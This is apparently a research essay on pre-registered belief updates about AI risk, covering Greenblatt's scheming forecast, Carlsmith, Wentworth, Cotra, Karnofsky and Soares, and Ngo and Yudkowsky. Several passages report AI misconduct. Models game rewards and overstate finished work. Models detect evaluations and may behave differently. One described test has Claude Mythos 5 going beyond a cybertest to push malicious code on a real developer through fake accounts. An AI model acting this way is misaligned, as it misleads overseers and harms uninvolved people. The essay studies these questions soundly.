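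They also gave Claude particular theories to reason from, including the theory that traits that occur together in people also occur together in models. Researchers can use this method to get advance predictions from a theory even if its author declines to make any. None of the theories clearly led to better predictions than Claude's own intuition. A theorist could fairly object that Claude had misapplied the theory, but would then have to say what the theory does predict.

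## Writing down in advance how evidence will change a probability

Theorists who will not predict an experiment's result can still say how each possible result would change their minds. A list of such statements, published before the results arrive, is a schedule of updates. Christiano's schedule for the olympiad bet was short, covering two beliefs and a single event. In January 2025, Greenblatt published a much longer one about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later.

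### Greenblatt's forecast

In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) gave about a 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be schemers. He also asked how much that probability would change before such AIs exist. He might learn almost nothing before dangerous systems arrived, or he might be nearly certain either way by then.

He expected something in between. If scheming turned out to be a big problem, he thought there was a 55 percent chance that researchers would find "smoking guns" before very powerful AI, and a 45 percent chance that they would find none by then.

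These figures imply how much an absence of smoking guns should reassure him. Suppose that "a big problem" means the same thing as the 25 percent event, and that a smoking gun never turns up unless the AIs are schemers. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.45, which lowers 25 percent to 13. If false alarms are possible, a smoking gun no longer proves the case either:

| Chance of a false alarm if the AIs are not schemers | Credence after a smoking gun | Credence if none appears |
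|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 79% | 13.6% |

By FRI's measure, learning whether a smoking gun appears would provide 41 percent of the maximum value of information in the first row and 25 percent in the second. The best questions about 2030 in FRI's study provided 5 to 10 percent for the typical participant. But until very powerful AI exists, nobody can be sure that no smoking gun will appear, and even then most of the uncertainty would remain.

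The rest of Greenblatt's schedule covers two kinds of evidence. One is the design of future systems and how developers train them, which he expected to affect his probability strongly. He considered three properties:

- **Opaque goal-directed reasoning** is the ability to plan toward a goal without writing the plan down in words that people can read.
- **Opaque recurrence and depth** in the architecture would let an AI carry long chains of thought forward as raw numbers. Researchers call this "neuralese".
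- **The source of the AI's capabilities** matters because a system that learned mostly by imitating human text has had less practice at pursuing rewards than one that learned mostly by trial and error.

A schemer has to work out that pretending would benefit it, and an AI that can only do its hard thinking in readable text would have to do this where its overseers could read it. Architectural properties like this are also useful in a schedule because a schemer cannot easily hide them, since developers know what architecture they built even if they do not know the system's goals.

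The other kind of evidence is direct observation. Greenblatt's list includes catching AIs in various types of bad behavior, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. It also includes reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and the results of training AIs to seem willing to accept correction and mostly uninterested in the distant future.

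### What a consistent schedule allows

Conservation of expected evidence restricts any schedule of this kind. Suppose someone at 25 percent sees a 40 percent chance of bad news that would lift them to 45 percent. The other branch is then fixed:

0.25 = 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × x, so x ≈ 0.117

Suppose someone gives a bad outcome a 25 percent probability, sees a 40 percent chance of bad news, and would move to 45 percent if it came. If the bad news does not come, they must fall to about 11.7 percent, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, has to equal the current one. People often plan to become more worried after bad news and to stay where they are otherwise. But someone who would be at 45 percent in one case and 25 in the other should already be at 33. Greenblatt's schedule accordingly includes "baseline negative updates".

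The same numbers imply that the person thinks the bad news is 72 percent likely if the AIs are schemers and 29 percent likely if they are not. A critic who thinks it is equally likely in both cases can say exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when a theorist says only that a result would be "concerning".

There is also a limit on what a long run of evidence can do. If p is today's credence and q is some higher one, then:

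P(credence ever reaches q) ≤ p / q

Suppose a person at 25 percent stops looking at evidence the moment they reach 75. Their final credence must average 25 percent, so they can end at 75 in at most one case in three, and reaching that maximum requires falling to zero in all the others. The same limit applies to ever reaching 75, even if their credence later falls. Someone who says "I'm at 25 percent, but I'll probably be at 75 once we have real agents" should already be above 37.5 percent.

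### When to expect more worry

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to people's reactions to new models. He described how, when a company releases something like GPT-4, people are impressed and many who had not worried about misaligned AI become much more worried. This makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, or if they received other surprising evidence, such as experts signing letters and quitting their jobs. It makes less sense if they had expected the improvement, because they should have already taken it into account.

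Carlsmith gives two rules that follow from the limit above. Nobody should be more than 50 percent confident that their credence will double, or more than 10 percent confident that it will rise tenfold.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent. They also think there is a 60 percent chance that AI agents will be running large companies within ten years, and they know they would raise their estimate to 10 percent if that happened. Those last two figures imply a chance of at least 6 percent today, so it is a mistake to wait for the agents to appear before raising the estimate. One of the skeptics in FRI's study found this kind of inconsistency in their own forecast and multiplied the forecast by ten.

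A person can still reasonably think they will probably become more worried. The rule restricts the average change, so a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. Someone at 25 percent can coherently assign a 90 percent chance to rising to 27 and a 10 percent chance to falling to 7. Anyone waiting for a rare piece of good news, such as a solution to alignment, is in roughly this position, because every year without it should make them a little more worried.

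Carlsmith also points out that people should expect to move toward the truth. In the example with the 40 percent chance of bad news, a person who starts at 25 percent would move to 36 percent on average if the AIs are schemers and to 21 percent if they are not. The person can't predict which way they will move because they don't know which is the case, but an opponent who is convinced that schemers are coming can predict the rise.

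A person's worry can rise repeatedly without any error on their part. A credence that is equally likely to go up or down at each step will rise three times in a row one time in eight. If the person published a schedule, readers can at least check whether each rise followed a listed event and whether good news ever lowered the credence.

### How the schedule had fared by late 2026

By December 2026 some of the conditions that Greenblatt had associated with scheming were present and others were not.

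Models had become much better at opaque reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Greenblatt's first property depends on this ability, although solving a contest problem silently is not the same as silently planning to deceive anyone.

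*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. This also makes smoking guns harder to find. If the chance of finding one in a world with schemers fell from 55 to 30 percent, finding none would lower Greenblatt's probability from 25 percent to 19 percent instead of 13.

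Greenblatt noted in 2026 that AI had come a considerable part of the way to fully automated AI research without neuralese. He now thought neuralese was less likely to arrive before full automation, but still likely to arrive before AIs make human experts obsolete.

Reward hacking was common. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt complained that AIs oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished tasks when they clearly haven't. He has said he was wrong to expect companies to train such faults away before release. But he had also expected models this prone to cheating to cover it up or deny it more often when asked, and he had expected stronger model organisms of scheming by now.

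*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In one run, it tried to insert malicious code into a real developer's software and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. This is alarming, but it is poor evidence of scheming in Greenblatt's sense, because the model was cheating at the task it had been given, and nothing about the attack suggests that it was behaving well elsewhere in order to gain power later.

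Greenblatt does not seem to have published a revised schedule or a new figure to replace the 25 percent. In 2026 he said that he had lowered his probability of scheming before the full automation of AI research by "a decent amount", mainly because neuralese, a property he had named in advance, had become less likely by then. He had also come to think that training gives more predictable results than he had expected. He had become more pessimistic about how competently companies would handle the risk, but that is a separate question from how likely scheming is.

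He also tried to reconstruct the probability he would have given in 2024 that models as capable as those of early 2026 would be schemers, and settled on about 2 percent. An unpublished draft from October 2024 gave about 4 percent for significantly more capable systems. Readers can't check either number, and hindsight may have biased the reconstruction. If the 2 percent is right, though, well-behaved models should hardly have reassured him, because he already thought they were unlikely to be schemers. Even proof that no current model is a schemer would lower his 25 percent only to about 23.5.

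Other researchers who started near 25 percent have also lowered their estimates. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the probability of scheming at about 15 percent for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold; its author might have guessed 25 percent in 2022. In 2023, Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans would scheme, and later said maybe 20. A fall from 25 to 15 percent requires slightly less than one bit of evidence.

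In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked how anyone could falsify a view on which better test results might hide a worse situation. Greenblatt replied that worse scores would have concerned him more, so better scores count as good news. Since early 2025 he had expected bad behavior to become rarer while the worst cases became more severe. He said that events had "roughly matched" this, except for a recent, unexpected spike in misbehavior. By his own account, the spike should have raised his concern, but he attached no probabilities to this forecast on the podcast, so listeners cannot work out by how much.

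### When the model suspects a test

Greenblatt also told Patel that models probably detect that they are being tested in most alignment audits. This weakens the evidence from good behavior, because a schemer that detects a test has a strong incentive to pass it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that models which are not schemers pass a test 98 percent of the time. Schemers pass 40 percent of the time if they don't recognize the test, and always pass if they do. Someone who starts at 25 percent would then update as follows:

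| Share of tests that a schemer recognizes | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 83.3% |
| 96% | 24.9% | 28.6% |

In the last row, the test provides almost no evidence about scheming. Even a failure is weak evidence of it, because schemers hardly ever fail and most failures come from ordinary faults.

The 96 percent figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in that share of cases. The table is a worst case, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test without being sure, and may behave the same either way.

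It is less clear how often the suspicion changes behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator looked at the model's internal activations. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and without that estimate nobody can say which row of the table is closest.

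A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a weaker excuse for bad behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the hacking incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation will do the same damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

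Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models know they are being evaluated. A schedule of updates should therefore give separate numbers for good behavior in tests the model recognized and in tests it did not.

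## Experiments that theorists named as tests of their own views

Some theorists have said that a particular experiment or finding should count for or against their own view. Wentworth did this twice, Cotra did it once with strong reservations, and Karnofsky and Soares tried to name such tests for each other.

### Wentworth's prediction about bacteria

In 2021, while Ngo was asking for advance predictions from expected utility theory, Wentworth offered one about bacteria without having seen any data on it. The theory is roughly that an agent that never wastes resources behaves as if it assigned consistent values to everything it can gain or lose. Yudkowsky relies on this theory when he argues that capable AI systems will pursue goals coherently.

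A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, membrane lipids and other chemicals, and it can often make one from another by several routes. Wentworth predicted that at any moment someone could assign a value to each of these chemicals (metabolites) such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose a cell can turn A into B at the cost of some energy, and can turn B back into A without recovering any. If both reactions are running, the values must satisfy two conditions:

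value of B ≥ value of A + value of energy

value of A ≥ value of B

Adding them gives 0 ≥ value of energy, which means energy is worthless to the cell. But if energy does have value, at most one of the reactions should run. With A worth 5 and the energy worth 1, the cell should make B only if B is worth at least 6, and convert it back only if B is worth at most 5.

Biologists call such a loop a futile cycle. The same reasoning works for a network of any size. By a standard result about linear inequalities, consistent positive values exist exactly when no combination of the active reactions uses up resources and produces none, if spent fuel doesn't count as a resource. Researchers therefore only need to look for loops that burn energy, rather than guess the values.

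The best-known candidate mostly fits the prediction. *E. coli* can use one molecule of the energy carrier ATP to add a phosphate to fructose-6-phosphate, then remove the phosphate without recovering the ATP. According to *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics*, cells regulate this loop tightly and usually keep it minimal. But the same paper describes another loop that used 8.2 percent of the ATP *E. coli* produced when it was growing slowly enough to take about 69 hours to double. The waste increased as growth slowed, when the cells should have had the least energy to spare.

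*Controlled burn* (Jakowec and Finkel, 2025) reviews several more exceptions. Some nitrogen-fixing bacteria spend energy pumping back in ammonium that leaked out as ammonia. This hardly counts against Wentworth, because he exempted processes that a cell cannot stop. *Fibrobacter succinogenes*, which lives in the stomachs of cattle, is a harder case because it builds up its glycogen store while breaking it down.

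Wentworth said an exception would probably mean that the cell was getting something useful that nobody had noticed. When another participant objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any result, Wentworth replied that it was a second falsifiable prediction. He said it would count very heavily against the theory if researchers investigated an exception and found no such benefit.

Biologists have proposed many functions, including producing heat and making reactions easier to control. In one computer model of *E. coli*, keeping the enzymes for both directions of a pathway wasted energy but shortened the delay when the food supply changed. Showing that a proposed function is real is harder. When *E. coli* stops growing, it makes the sugar trehalose, moves it out through its inner membrane, splits it into glucose and takes the glucose back in. Jakowec and Finkel suggest that this lets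 the cell monitor its carbon supply. Yet a mutant that could not split the trehalose had more ATP than normal cells and outcompeted them when grown together. The loop may still help the cell in some natural environment, but Wentworth set no limit on how long to keep looking for one. His fallback would be much stronger if anyone who proposed a function also had to name conditions in which losing the loop would harm the cell.

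Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a whole cell. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* comes close. It describes a computer search of one bacterium's reaction network and lists the 130 smallest energy-burning loops. However, these are loops the cell could run, and Wentworth's test requires measuring which ones it does run.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence in the alignment debate. Wentworth called the prediction quite trivial for anyone who understands the theory deeply, and a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to limit waste. Wentworth also distinguishes this kind of efficiency from consequentialism, so finding it in bacteria would be little help in predicting whether AI systems will try to steer the future.

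### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

Wentworth's own theory, the natural abstraction hypothesis, matters more directly for alignment. It holds that the physical world has natural summaries, and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble everything about the molecules' motion except a few quantities such as their total energy. A human and a superintelligence would both have to use those quantities to predict the gas. If the things people care about are natural in this sense, an AI will have concepts close to the human ones, and developers could look for those concepts inside the AI and direct it toward them. Otherwise, the AI may have no concept that matches what people mean.

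Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims and proposed an experiment for each:

- The information that matters far away from a system fits into a short summary. To test this, researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how much information reaches its distant parts.
- These summaries are the concepts people use. Researchers would check whether people recognize what the simulation produces.
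- Many kinds of mind learn the same summaries. Researchers would train different AI systems in an environment whose abstractions they already know, and look for those abstractions inside each system.

Wentworth's ultimate test would use a program that finds the natural concepts in any environment, which he called a thermometer for abstractions. He would run it on the real world and see whether it returned concepts like trees and cars. A reader complained that the plan did not explain what would count as success or failure.

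Wentworth gave himself six months. In an update, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that the experiments were not yet feasible because calculating by brute force which information survives at a distance takes far too long. He had hoped to approximate chaotic systems piece by piece, but a small region doesn't show what information chaos will erase. He had turned to theory instead, and felt very close to a program that could extract the abstractions from a simulation. Four years later, Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) described the research as "wide open" and still in need of its next foothold. He had meanwhile raised his credence that the things humans care about are natural abstractions from about 70 percent to at least 85 percent, which takes about 1.3 bits of evidence. He got none of that evidence from the thermometer.

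Other researchers have in effect been testing the third claim. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. One of their measures uses captioned images. For each image and its caption, they find the ten other images that a vision model treats as most similar and the ten other captions that a language model treats as most similar, then count how many image-caption pairs appear on both lists. With 1,001 pairs, the lists from unrelated models would overlap by 1 percent by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew with the models' ability.

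Two studies supported them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's numerical representations into another's without any matching examples to learn from, which would hardly be possible if the two sets of representations had nothing in common. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Among the models that predict the energy of materials, those with better predictions had representations more similar to the best model's. This is better evidence for Wentworth than agreement between chatbots, since many of these models learned from the positions of atoms and not from human writing. But a model's training data influenced its representations more than its architecture did, and on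 structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that contained little information.

The evidence became more contested in 2026, when Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best match tends to be higher for the deeper pair even if the models are unrelated. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this and for model width, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how close.

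*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more similar before training (0.864 on a common scale) than after it (0.612). At least part of their similarity must therefore come from their shared design.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies conflict largely because some define agreement more strictly than others. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for the best-matching layer can create a false trend. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the individual models without comparing them. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had offered separate evidence of shared global structure, using the shortest network of links that connects all the items.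 Shi and colleagues showed that about 88 percent of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the local one.

On balance, the third claim has survived in a weak form, since capable models do agree about which things are similar. Wentworth attributes this agreement to natural summaries in the world, but it could come from the human text and photographs that most of these models learned from. The agreement also falls well short of showing that models contain a concept an engineer could find and use as a goal. Because Wentworth never said how much agreement the hypothesis requires, its supporters can accept almost any of these results. One critic complained that when he pointed out that many systems fail to converge, supporters agreed and then moved on to another part of the hypothesis.

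### Cotra's test of training by human feedback

In 2022 Cotra argued that if developers race ahead by training powerful AI mainly on human ratings, the likely result is an AI takeover. She reasoned that training will favor deception whenever deceiving the raters scores better than honesty. She put the overall chance of doom from AI at about 25 percent and listed many experiments that could help reduce it. But she found it hard to name a realistic experiment on existing models that would greatly reduce her worry and that her critics would also accept as fair.

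Her argument is consistent with a model behaving well for as long as people can catch and correct it, and her critics expect good behavior anyway. Good behavior in today's models is therefore about as likely under either view, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to score better, does not always find the best-scoring behavior. Cotra said she would become much less worried if machine-learning researchers could consistently predict in which direction it would fall short. The test makes sense because many of her critics expect training to leave an AI with honest habits even where deception would score better. People who could predict the shortfalls of current models would have earned some trust in that forecast.

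Cotra doubted that machine-learning researchers would consider this a fair test. Their objection would be reasonable, because someone can have good grounds for doubting a takeover without being able to predict the quirks of training. But if success would reassure Cotra a great deal, failure must leave her at least slightly more worried than before, so the test would treat the critics' inability to predict those quirks as evidence against their view.

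Nobody seems to have run the experiment in this form. The closest evidence comes from the attempts to forecast how training generalizes, where Hunter and colleagues concluded that results had repeatedly surprised the field. This gives Cotra no reason to worry less about the risk. She thought researchers would make more progress by assuming the risk is real and trying to reduce it than by looking for experiments to settle whether it exists.

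### Karnofsky and Soares on automating alignment research

In late 2022 Soares told Karnofsky that his essays on AI risk had left out a key difficulty. They discussed it at length on Slack, then revised a summary until both were reasonably happy with it. The revision probably took longer than the discussion. Karnofsky published the summary as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

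Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it tends to gather resources, keep its options open and avoid being turned off, and does not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that pushing AIs to achieve ever more ambitious results would probably produce such an AI. They disagreed about whether developers have a safer way to build an AI that makes major progress on alignment. Karnofsky thought there might be several. Soares saw a deep tension between making an AI that useful and keeping it safe, and thought most people were not seriously facing it.

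Karnofsky described a training method that he considered unusually safe. Developers would build a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. If this method had at least a 20 percent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think developers might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance were 10 percent or less, he would think they needed a major advance.

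Soares was about 85 percent confident that the method would fail. He argued that a model can't predict what Alice does at the frontier of knowledge without learning habits such as removing obstacles and reconsidering its aims. These habits are everywhere in human behavior, and small errors in them will show up as a lack of progress. He thought avoiding terrible actions was harder to learn, because even a selfish Alice would rarely murder anyone, so the data seldom reveal her values. Nothing would correct a mistake about those values once the model was doing research unlike anything in its training.

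Karnofsky's more important crux was whether alignment research needs this kind of reflection at all. He could imagine a system that did excellent research while being dumb in many other ways. He therefore proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time did really useful alignment research, at least some of them still seemed silly or unreflective, and "we're all still here", a condition that will be met whenever anyone is able to check the test.

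Soares suggested as a standard that an AI be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list of recent work, which included several interpretability papers, a post on shard theory and one of Wentworth's theorems. The paper also had to really grapple with the problem and not rely on a trick. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AIs were fairly often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

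This is a better test than most, because people holding the two views would expect different results, and one possible result would count against its author. Soares approved of its explicitness but was less optimistic that it would give a clear signal. People had often placed hope in alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless, so he and Karnofsky might disagree about whether a paper was any good. Karnofsky also saw that if he found the AI's papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think events had supported his own view. A panel of judges they both accepted would have helped.

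Neither gave probabilities for the result. Suppose Soares thought such a paper had a 10 percent chance of appearing if he was right and a 60 percent chance if he was wrong. Seeing one would lower his confidence that he was right from 85 percent to about 49 percent, and he could not then dismiss it as a minor surprise. But his pessimism about AI in general would hardly change, because he regarded this as only one of many ways things could go wrong.

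Karnofsky came to see the problem as a plausible reason alignment could be very hard, but he did not adopt Soares's view. He doubted that Soares had thought the problem through as well as Soares believed. Soares traced his confidence to an imaginary game in which he names a way for the AI to go wrong and an opponent names training data that would have prevented it. He expected to win but admitted that the players would have trouble agreeing on whose story was less believable.

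Karnofsky's half of the test becomes relevant once AI systems often lead work of that quality in other sciences. If they still contribute nothing original to alignment, he should become more worried. Soares's half has become harder to apply because Karnofsky assumed only a small amount of reinforcement learning. A later reviewer of the exchange noted that reinforcement learning looked much more important after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so Soares could argue that newer systems fall outside the test's terms.

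### Carlsmith's experiments on scheming

In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith calls theoretical arguments like his own only "somewhat useful" and ends with research directions for testing parts of the argument separately. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and expect good scores now to bring power later to itself or other AIs. Researchers can also study whether scheming protects an AI's goals, as the usual story assumes. Training might keep changing those goals anyway, and then the AI would have much less reason to scheme.

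These experiments differ in how much they could change Carlsmith's mind. He already expected many advanced AIs to understand their situation, so evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested should barely affect his estimate. He was much less sure that AIs would develop long-term goals or that scheming would protect those goals, so results on either question should change it more.

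## Ngo's request for advance predictions and Yudkowsky's answers

Cotra, Karnofsky and Soares discussed tests that researchers might run one day. Ngo instead asked what the theory behind Yudkowsky's pessimism had already predicted correctly. He raised the question in his third conversation with Yudkowsky, on September 14, 2021, and they argued about it for 50 minutes before changing the subject without agreeing.

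### Consequentialism and expected utility

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a search for actions whose outcomes score highly by some standard. In the first two conversations he used a cat as a simple example. A cat can start from many positions and still catch the mouse, so something in it must be finding movements that work. Its visual cortex, which recognizes the mouse, does little or no such searching.

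Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from effective search, whatever does the searching. He asked people to imagine a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that always emits the output that will lead to the most paperclips. He said it would be deadly, because killing its operators is a way to get more paperclips. Ngo asked about a planner that only solves imaginary problems. Yudkowsky granted that it might be a little safer, but said anyone could make it dangerous by describing the real world to it.

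Expected utility theory puts numbers on such a search. An agent gives each outcome a value, or utility, and rates a plan by weighting those values by their probabilities:

expected utility = sum of (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

A plan with a 30 percent chance of something worth 10 has an expected utility of 3, so it beats a plan with an 80 percent chance of something worth 3, which has an expected utility of 2.4. The usual argument for expected utility theory is that others can exploit an agent who violates it. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. They start with an apple, trade it for a plum, then a pear, then an apple again, and have lost three dollars. Yudkowsky thought people might grasp his concept of utility if they worked through a few dozen cases like this.

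Yudkowsky also thinks the pattern is simple, and that this is why it generalizes so far beyond the situations that produced it. For example, humans evolved to survive on the savanna but were able to go to the moon.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes Shah's summary of how this leads to catastrophe, with Yudkowsky's corrections. According to the summary, any plan big enough to save or destroy the world has to anticipate obstacles and find ways around them. Developers keep selecting for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that plan this way. But this selection does not determine the plans' goals, and surviving and gaining power help with most goals. Yudkowsky asked Shah to say that catastrophe follows "by default", and not to call this Yudkowsky's main argument, because Yudkowsky had tailored it to Ngo's questions.

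Shah agreed that such reasoning is frightening and that developers will build systems that reason this way. He was more hopeful because he thought the reasoning might end up aimed at a good enough goal without much effort. People can therefore accept the theory and still reject Yudkowsky's forecast.

### What Ngo asked for

Ngo accepted that consequentialism was important but doubted that it was precise enough to support confident claims about AI systems nobody had seen. Evolutionary theory has led to many new findings, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed his was. He said it would be strange if a theory yielded strong claims about things nobody can yet check but nothing about things people can check.

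People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have. Ngo thought falsifiable predictions were nearly the only reliable protection against this, and he was surprised that Yudkowsky did not at least regret the lack of them.

Ngo later explained that he wanted a way to tell a well-defined concept from an evocative metaphor. For example, money flows and economies can be turbulent, but nobody should expect fluid dynamics to forecast a recession. When Yudkowsky said that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if George Soros told him that something followed from reflexivity, Soros's theory of how investors' beliefs affect markets. A full explanation would have been better, but Yudkowsky had said he did not know how to give one, so Ngo asked for predictions instead, much as one asks for a bet.

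### Predictions that common sense already makes

Yudkowsky first answered that his theory's deep predictions rarely look impressive, because people have already made them on shallower grounds. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which explains human desires by how they helped our ancestors reproduce. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy orgasms. Yudkowsky imagined a skeptic calling this common sense, and replied that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. He argued that if evolution had not shaped desire, people might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

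Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. Yudkowsky called these "Not advance predictions, but predictions nonetheless."

Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, but Ngo also expected people to want things and to get around regulations. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore close to 1, and these facts provide almost no evidence about what training will do to a neural network.

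One reader of the conversation defended Yudkowsky by saying that most correct theories make no amazing predictions and simply unify what people already expected for separate reasons. Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit the past. Yudkowsky replied that this happens only when someone derives the predictions invalidly. Ngo answered that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his validly.

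Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. Someone has to judge what expected utility theory implies about a neural network, and already knowing the answer can bias that judgment. An advance prediction tests the judgment as well as the theory. The analogy to evolutionary psychology also helps Ngo more than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said that with a lot more work, one could derive detailed new predictions from evolutionary psychology about how closely desires track reproductive benefits. The nearest equivalent for expected utility is Wentworth's prediction about bacteria, which came only after the conversation.

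Yudkowsky then asked what new prediction the notion of probability had ever made. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. In that case, Yudkowsky said, every algorithm that uses expected utility should count in his favor, but he thought this a cheap kind of success that revealed little about AI. Another reader later proposed just such an example, the Bellman equation used in reinforcement learning:

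value of a state = immediate reward + expected value of the next state under the best action

DeepMind's Atari-playing programs relied on the theory. Ngo was not sure how much this helped Yudkowsky's case. This example shows that engineers can use the theory to design an agent, but not that a network trained in some other way will become one.

### Two examples of general intelligence

Yudkowsky next answered that natural selection and humans were the only major examples of general optimizers to learn from. He said people could either reason carefully about them or profess humility and rely on some unstated theory instead. Ngo replied that this made it worse that nobody had used Yudkowsky's theory to predict anything new about natural selection or humans.

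The two examples contain a lot of data, and some of it fits badly. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make. They choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No fixed set of utilities allows both choices.

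Yudkowsky explains such cases by describing humans as broken approximations of the theory, who succeed only insofar as they resemble it. When Ngo brought up the instinct not to kill, which people do not experience as a means to anything, Yudkowsky called this a flaw in people's awareness of their own consequentialism rather than a departure from it. That may be true, but unless he says how large a departure would count against the theory, human behavior can hardly contradict it.

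### Acting without a tested theory

Yudkowsky also said that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, just as he would love to have ten billion dollars. He compared working without one to being lost in a forest. A lost person can work out which way is probably north and start walking without an experimentally tested theory of forests, though with less confidence than if they had a map. He also said that political superforecasters do well on murkier questions without any explicit theory.

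This is a good reason to act on an untested theory, but it doesn't settle how much to trust one. When Ngo asked for the chance that some unexpected "miracle" would save humanity, Yudkowsky said it was less than 10 percent, largely because people were unprepared to take advantage of one. That is a lot of confidence to place in an untested theory. He argued that survival requires something specific to go right, and that expecting a particular lucky surprise is like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched. Ngo was less pessimistic about humanity's situation than Yudkowsky, so flaws in the theory behind that pessimism mattered to him.

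The superforecasters are a poor example for Yudkowsky because they earned their reputation with hundreds of scored predictions, the kind of evidence Ngo was asking for.

Yudkowsky complained that people demand advance predictions selectively. He asked whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the theories in Christiano's essay on takeoff had made. The question is fair, although Christiano did at least commit in that essay to a forecast of how fast world output would double.

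### The advance prediction and the agents of 2026

Yudkowsky offered one prediction about AI itself. He said that a large neural network, trained until it solves many novel problems, would tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events, and to roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Ngo answered that he was asking for *successful* predictions, and nobody could check this one in 2021.

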